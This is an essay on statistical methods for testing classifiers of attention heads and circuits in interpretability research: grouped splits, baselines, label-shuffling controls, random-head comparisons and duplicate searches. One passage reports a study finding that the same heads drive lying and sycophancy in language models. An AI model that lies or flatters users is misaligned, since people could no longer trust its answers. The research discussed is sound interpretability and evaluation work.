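### A connection classifier tested on new networks

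In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier of connections on networks and tasks it had not seen. Each network was a small transformer trained to carry out a known program, so they could compare the classifier's output with a correct circuit. The classifier used activations and gradients as well as weights, so applying it to a new network required running that network.

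Tan and colleagues put two cases in the same group if their programs had the same template or structure, if an analysis proved that the programs behaved identically, or if their circuits were the same or had the same shape and roles. They also grouped cases linked by a chain of such matches. Of the 92 original cases, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, so they dropped the duplicates. Randomly splitting the original cases would often have put the same circuit on both sides of the split.

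The training set had 25 cases in seven groups, and the test set had 16 cases in 16 groups. The classifier's median AUC on the test cases was 0.946. A version that couldn't pass information between connections scored 0.926, which suggests that most of the performance came from each connection's own inputs. The test also covered some larger networks, with up to 1,520 connections compared with at most 262 in training.

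This is much better evidence of generalisation than a random split of one network's connections. However, the networks are small and built by a common procedure, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to that setting. Another method, which they fitted separately to each case without using the known circuit, had a median AUC of 0.950. The trained classifier's advantage would therefore be that it avoids a new search for each case, not that it is more accurate.

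### Other training runs and model families

A claim about retrained copies of a network requires several training runs that differ only in their random seed. The researcher labels the components in every run by the same procedure and holds out whole runs for testing. The classifier should not receive a head's number within its layer, because that number is arbitrary and head 1 of layer 3 may do different jobs in different runs.

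In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared previous-token heads in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged at very similar times, usually after about 1,000 training steps. A single curve for the strongest previous-token attention at each step explained 95% of the variation across all runs and sizes.

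The heads' positions were less consistent. In Pythia-14M, for example, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A classifier that had learned the layer from one run could fail on another, even though the same kind of head had formed. Trott identified the heads only by their attention, so the study doesn't show whether they had the same effect on the output.

Most models are not available in versions trained from different seeds, though Trott suggests Pythia and OLMo 2 as practical options. Models fine-tuned from one base are not a substitute. They share most of what they learned in pretraining, so they belong in one group. Gupta and colleagues found eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the base model on about 200 general assistant examples. Replacing the outputs of the same eight heads restored 54–73% of the answers the new models lost to cues.

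Results from one pair of networks may not hold for another. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) presents a method that learns to map the importance of a small model's components onto a larger model. The method worked best from the 1B to the 3B version of Llama 3, and less well across larger size gaps and in Qwen 2.5. Xu found that even the type of attention pattern that mattered for the IOI task differed between models. A claim about other model families therefore needs to be tested on several held-out families, not just several sizes of one.

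*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a stricter version of this test, in which the researcher commits to a prediction and its threshold before generating any test networks. Bugaud applied it to a claim about units in Elman networks, a simple recurrent design. On 300 new networks, the prediction had an AUC of 0.97, and at the threshold chosen in advance it had 97.8% precision and 92.0% recall. The procedure rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses.

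These results don't show that a similar prediction would work for transformers. Large language models are also too expensive to train by the hundred, but a researcher can follow the same procedure on a smaller scale by fixing a head classifier, its inputs and its threshold before labelling a second network.

### Choosing settings inside the training folds

Any choice that depends on labels must use only the training data and should use the same kind of split as the final test. Suppose a researcher holds out layer 5 of GPT-2 small. To choose between a logistic regression and a decision tree, the researcher should hold out each of the other 11 layers in turn. A random split could favour a model that recognises layers, which would then do badly on layer 5.

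Yang and Song used five outer folds for testing and four inner folds for choosing settings, and kept all data from each prompt in the same fold at both levels. When they subtracted cell averages from the spectral features, they calculated the averages from training prompts only. Tan and colleagues compared 46 versions of their classifier, with 18 combinations of settings for each, using only the 25 training cases. They weighted each fold by its number of groups so that a fold with eight related cases would not count more than one with four cases from two groups.

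Keeping track of data used in earlier studies is also important. Yang and Song repeated their analysis on 500 new prompts for Qwen3 and found a gain of 0.232 for sinks that formed exactly two layers later, but they had examined 128 of these prompts in an earlier analysis. On the other 372, the gain was 0.102, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.223. The earlier use may not be the only reason for the drop, but they rightly don't treat the 0.232 gain as an independent replication.

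Reusing test labels is hard to avoid with GPT-2 small because the IOI circuit has been public since 2022. A researcher who chose weight statistics after reading about the name mover heads has already used some of the test labels. A task whose circuit nobody has published would provide a cleaner test.

### Uncertainty between groups

The interval around a score should reflect variation between the groups the claim is about. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws groups at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% interval. For a claim about new layers, the researcher draws whole layers. For a claim about new heads on new tasks, the researcher draws heads and tasks separately and recalculates the score from the drawn heads' results on the drawn tasks.

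The choice of group can change the conclusion. Yang and Song resampled whole prompts and got an interval of 0.028 to 0.087 for their gain of 0.056. This interval reflects uncertainty about new prompts in the same four models. The gains in the individual models were 0.203, 0.032, 0.007 and −0.094. Treating these as four independent models gives an average of 0.037 and a rough 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.23. Even that may be too narrow, since two of the models belong to the Qwen family and two to the GLM family.

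Yang and Song also repeated the analysis, leaving out one model each time, and the pooled gain remained positive. This shows that no single model was responsible for the result. They did not train on three models and test on the fourth, so this was not a test on new models.

Other intervals measure different sources of variation. Tan and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.903 ± 0.016, where ± 0.016 is the variation between random seeds for training the classifier and doesn't include variation between the 16 test cases. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) calculates intervals by sampling inputs and interventions, and applies them to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. These intervals can show how well a claim about that circuit holds on new inputs, but not whether it holds in another network.

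### With three tasks or one network

Three tasks are too few for a useful interval. If a classifier scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on three held-out tasks, a standard 95% interval for the average runs from 0.55 to 1.05, beyond the highest possible score. A bootstrap interval would run from 0.7 to 0.9, which is too narrow. Even if the tasks were a random sample, the range from the lowest to the highest of three scores would contain the median score for all tasks only 75% of the time.

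The researcher should therefore report each score separately. The average can also be misleading. Yang and Song divided the prompts for one model into five families and held out each in turn. For sinks forming one layer later, the average gain was 0.150, but the median was zero. One family had a gain of 0.760, and the changes in the other four summed to almost zero.

Comparisons between classifiers are also weak with only three tasks. If two classifiers are equally good, one will beat the other on all three tasks a quarter of the time. Winning on every task meets the usual 5% threshold only if there are at least six tasks.

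No split of components from GPT-2 small alone can test a claim about other networks. The researcher can limit the claim to that network or label part of a second one. Success on one new network would show that the classifier hadn't learned only the peculiarities of GPT-2 small, but it would be little evidence of how often the classifier works. Success on all nine training runs of a Pythia model would be much stronger evidence. If the runs are independent, it would give 95% confidence that the classifier works on at least 72% of such runs.

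## Which baselines and controls expose leakage that a split has missed?

A split removes only the links between training and test components that the researcher anticipated. Others can remain, such as a near-copy in a distant layer or an input that reveals the label. Baselines and controls can reveal some of them by measuring how well a classifier scores without learning the property the claim is about.

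Checks of this kind on probes go back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). A probe that predicts a word's part of speech from a model's activations may use part-of-speech information encoded there, or it may memorise a label for each word. A control task assigns each word type a random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

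The same design suits a table of heads and tasks. The researcher gives each head one random label for all tasks and retrains the classifier. If it predicts the random labels on held-out tasks, it can recognise individual heads, and memorising them may account for part of its score on the real labels. However, a control task can be easier than the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control. Likewise, a head may belong to the circuits for some tasks and not others, but its control label is the same for every task.

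With only one task, each head appears once, so no classifier can learn random labels for individual heads. The control then has to assign random labels to groups of heads, such as layers.

### The layer-only baseline

A layer-only baseline is a classifier given only the layer index, trained and tested on the same folds as the real classifier. In GPT-2 small, ranking the heads from deepest to shallowest gives an AUC of 0.68 for membership of the IOI circuit, because half of the circuit's 26 heads are in the last three layers. A weight classifier with an AUC of 0.72 would be well above chance but only 0.04 better than this ranking. The problem wouldn't be visible in accuracy, because depth alone can't beat the 82% base rate.

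Depth predicts other labels too. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) studied questions that need two steps of reasoning. The heads that mattered more for the intermediate step had a median layer of 23, compared with 31 for those that mattered more for the final answer. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) grouped heads from several architectures by their activation patterns and found that the heads clustered by relative depth. A baseline for new networks should therefore use the layer's position as a fraction of the network's depth.

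The form of the baseline also matters within one network. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested whether a score for each layer predicts how well adding a vector at that layer steers the model. The correlation was still 0.51 after controlling for the layer index, but that control removes only a linear trend and would miss an effect that peaks in the middle layers. For a random split, a baseline that learns a separate rate for each layer is safer.

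A small gain over the depth baseline suggests that the classifier may rely on depth, but it may instead have learned something real about heads that closely follows depth. A large gain does not rule out leakage, because it can come from shared key and value weights or from an input computed from the label. For SAE features, the more useful baseline copies the description of the nearest training feature.

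### Shuffling labels within layers

To measure how well the classifier can score from what its inputs reveal about depth, the researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole pipeline, including any selection of inputs, and scores the result on the usual folds. With 144 heads, doing this a thousand times takes little compute.

A free shuffle spreads the 26 IOI labels over the whole network, so depth no longer predicts them and the AUC should average about 0.5. A clearly higher average suggests an error in the pipeline, such as using test labels to choose inputs. But a classifier trained on the real labels would still beat the free shuffle if it used only depth.

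Shuffling the labels within each layer still leaves six circuit heads in layer 10 and none in layer 1, and changes only which heads they are. The classifier can still learn the proportion of circuit heads in each layer, so the shuffled scores include whatever depth contributes. If the score on the real labels is not clearly higher, there is little evidence that the classifier can tell a circuit head from other heads in its layer.

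In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) applied this idea to positions in a text. They took the hidden state at each token of a model's written reasoning and patched it into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A probe had to predict, for held-out questions, whether that run gave the right answer. Patching in early states produced the right answer more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position.

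They trained control probes on two kinds of altered labels. The table gives the average AUC over 25 tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| One random label for all states at a position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The probes learned the random labels, so the hidden states must encode their position to some extent. But predicting from the success rate at each position gives an AUC of only about 0.55, so position explains little of the real score.

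Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels separately within each fold, which works when each position has many questions. If a fold had only two heads per layer, this would leave most labels unchanged, so a researcher studying heads should shuffle labels across the whole layer before making the folds. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) uses a similar design for probes that identify which parts of a protein line a pocket, shuffling labels within each protein and refitting the full pipeline after each shuffle.

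Refitting the model on shuffled labels matters because shuffling labels against fixed predictions gives too many false alarms. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper on software for auditing medical prediction models, reports that this shortcut had a false alarm rate of 7.8% instead of the intended 5% in simulated data with no signal or leakage.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) also shuffles head labels within layers. It tests whether the same heads matter most for lying and for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistakes. In Gemma 2 2B, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads. The overlap was significant in all eight models tested (p < 0.0001), so clustering by layer does not explain it. Each comparison is between two lists of heads from the same network, so it does not show that a classifier could recognise such heads.

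A shuffle within layers misses any leakage that operates inside a layer. Near-copies and inputs computed from labels raise the real score but not the shuffled ones, which makes the result look better. Where heads share key and value weights, researchers can also shuffle within each sharing group. A small p-value does not rule out leakage. Korkmaz ran four analyses of one dataset, including one with leaks added on purpose, and all four had p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles.

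### Random heads from the same layers

A researcher can also switch off the heads a classifier selects and compare the effect with that of switching off random sets of heads. Each random set should match the selected set's number of heads in each layer and exclude the selected heads. If b of R random sets have at least as large an effect, the p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1). With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

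Kadir and Sonntag show why one random set of heads is not enough as a control. They steered heads by forcing their attention onto one region of an image, and measured how far this moved the model towards the answer shown there. Single layer-matched random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84 on this measure, and none of the 12 selected sets steered significantly better than its 20 random sets. But when they blocked heads from attending to the image, two of the selected sets had a larger effect than all 250 of their random sets. They recommend drawing many random sets, matched on attention to the image as well as on layer.

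Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for heads that read text in images. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and written words can mislead them. For example, a model can mistake a cat for a goose when "Goose" is written over the picture. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B on images with misleading text when the team switched off heads in its vision encoder, which is similar to CLIP.

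| Images | No heads off | Selected heads off | Random same-layer heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50.7% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Medium | 48.6% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Hard | 46.7% | 46.9% | 46.0% |

The random heads did about as well as the selected ones on the easy and medium images. The selected heads did better only on the hard images, by 28 questions out of 3,166. None of these comparisons is firm, because each row used only one random draw. Liu and colleagues had stronger evidence from five CLIP models. The selected heads beat the best of 20 random sets from the late layers in each model, though by only 0.2 percentage points in the largest. Those random sets came from the same range of layers as the selected heads but did not match them layer by layer.

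*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compares selected heads with random heads from the same layers and with all the heads in those layers. The comparison with all the heads shows the largest effect a layer can have. In one small model, switching off four selected heads cut accuracy on a retrieval task from about 96% to 20%, while switching off four random heads from the same layer made no difference.

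Using only a few random sets can also make an effect look more certain than it is. In the earlier study of clustered heads, Xu used five random sets per test. In one test, the selected heads had an effect 36 standard deviations above that of the random sets. Xu considers this figure inflated because the five sets happened to have very similar effects.

None of these studies tested a classifier trained on labelled heads. A researcher could apply the control to the held-out heads that the classifier labels positive, drawing the random sets from the other held-out heads. This would show whether the predicted heads matter to the network, even if the original labels contain systematic errors. It would not expose near-copies, because a head that the classifier recognised from a near-copy in the training set can matter as much as any other. It can also miss real circuit heads if other heads take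 over their function, as the backup name movers do.

The comparison is useful even without an intervention. A classifier that has learned only how many IOI heads each layer of GPT-2 small has, and picks that many at random from each layer, would find about seven of the 26 on average. Picking 26 heads at random from the whole network would find about five. A classifier that selects heads in the same proportions across layers should therefore have to find more than seven.

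### Searching for near-duplicates after the split

A search for near-duplicates should compare heads using the classifier's own inputs, because the classifier can exploit only similarities that appear in those inputs. The researcher matches each test head to the most similar training head, checks how often the paired labels agree, and rescores the classifier without the test heads that have the closest matches. A sharp fall in the score suggests that the classifier relied on near-duplicates, unless the remaining test heads are harder to classify for other reasons.

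Korkmaz's results show that even a careful split can leave many such pairs. The dataset had 2,015 tumour samples from 14 studies of ovarian cancer, with measurements of 2,000 genes. When Korkmaz held out one study at a time, 21,435 pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 still had one member in the training set and the other in the test set. Some may be repeated measurements or samples from patients who took part in two studies. Korkmaz argues that the duplicates did not inflate the score because samples from one study stayed together. But the count includes only pairs that the split separated, so this argument does not rule out inflation.

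The effect on the score is unknown. Korkmaz reports an AUC of 0.61 for the careful analysis and 0.81 for a leaky one, but the difference is not a measure of natural leakage:

| Change to the analysis | Rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Using all genes instead of selecting 100 in each fold | 0.072 |
| Splitting samples at random instead of by study | 0.035 |
| Adding three leaky inputs on purpose | 0.093 |

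The number of pairs also depends heavily on the threshold and the scale of the inputs. Cosines are often high when all the values are positive, as norms and effective ranks are. For example, two hypothetical heads, one with an effective rank of 50 and a norm of 5 and the other with an effective rank of 40 and a norm of 8, have a cosine of 0.995, although one norm is 60% larger than the other. The researcher should therefore standardise each input using only the training heads before computing cosines, and report the count at several thresholds.

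A search for pairs can't find an input that leaks the outcome. Korkmaz's software scans for such inputs by measuring how well each input alone predicts the outcome. The scan missed a noisy copy of the outcome, which scored 0.54 against a threshold of 0.9. A joint test of all the inputs flagged the leaky analysis (p = 0.01) but not the careful one (p = 0.27). In simulations with a real signal, though, the joint test also flagged clean data.

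### Scrambled and untrained networks

A network's behaviour depends on how its weights are arranged, as well as on their sizes. Scrambling the weights tests whether a classifier relies on their arrangement. For a student project, *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) trained 60,000 small networks, each to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of image. A classifier given a network's weights correctly predicted which kind it was trained to recognise 71% of the time.

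Atkinson then permuted the neurons in some networks without permuting the matching weights. This preserves each layer's weight statistics but should make the network's behaviour random. With one layer scrambled, the classifier still did much better than chance, and its accuracy fell as Atkinson scrambled more layers. The classifier therefore seems to use both the arrangement of the weights and simpler statistics, but some of the remaining accuracy may have come from the unscrambled layers.

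A researcher could test a head classifier on scrambled heads, made by randomly reordering the residual stream dimensions that each head reads from and writes to, with a different order for each weight matrix. A scrambled head reads and writes the wrong information, but the singular values of its QK and OV matrices, its OV norm and its effective ranks do not change. Of the inputs to the classifier that Mechanistic Validity proposes, only the alignment with a reference head can change. A classifier using only the other inputs would give every scrambled head its original label, so its result is certain before the test is run.

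This would not be leakage, since heads in trained networks may have reliable statistical traces of their function. But it would undermine the proposal's claim that high accuracy is evidence that weight structure largely determines circuit membership, because these statistics stay the same when the function disappears. The test does not measure dependence between training and test heads.

An untrained network is a simpler control. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) groups the heads of GPT-2 small by how similarly they behave and compares the groups with roles in the IOI circuit. The groups had a purity of 0.81–0.85, where 1 would mean that no group mixes roles, but a network with random weights reached 0.70. On a stricter measure of agreement, the trained network scored 0.37–0.41 and the random one 0.05. The paper's significance test shuffles roles freely among the labelled heads, so it does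 not rule out that the groups partly reflect depth.

### The gap between random and blocked scores

A classifier may score much lower on a blocked split than on a random one because it relied on related heads, or only because new layers are harder. The two splits should at least use training sets of the same size. In GPT-2 small, holding out either one layer or 12 random heads leaves 132 heads for training.

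Computing AUC within each layer can narrow down why performance drops on held-out layers. Suppose the overall AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.65 while the average AUC within layers stays at 0.70. The classifier then ranks heads within a new layer as well as before, and only its ranking of heads from different layers has worsened.

If the AUC within layers falls too, the researcher can return the layer to the training set but leave out the two or three heads most similar to each test head. As a control, the researcher should also leave out the same number of random heads from that layer. If the score falls only when the similar heads are removed, near-copies are the more likely explanation. A gap of zero does not show that the classifier works on other networks, because both scores come from the same network.

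### What to report

- The population that the claim covers, and everything the training and test components still share.
- The number of components, positive labels and independent groups.
- The classifier's AUC, the layer-only AUC, and an interval for the difference that reflects variation between groups.
- The average and spread of scores with labels shuffled within layers and shuffled freely, and whether the whole pipeline was refitted.
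- The number of near-duplicates across the split at several thresholds, and the score without them.
- For interventions, the number of layer-matched random sets and the selected set's rank among them.
- Random and blocked scores from training sets of equal size, both overall and within layers.
- Any of these checks that the researcher did not run, and why.
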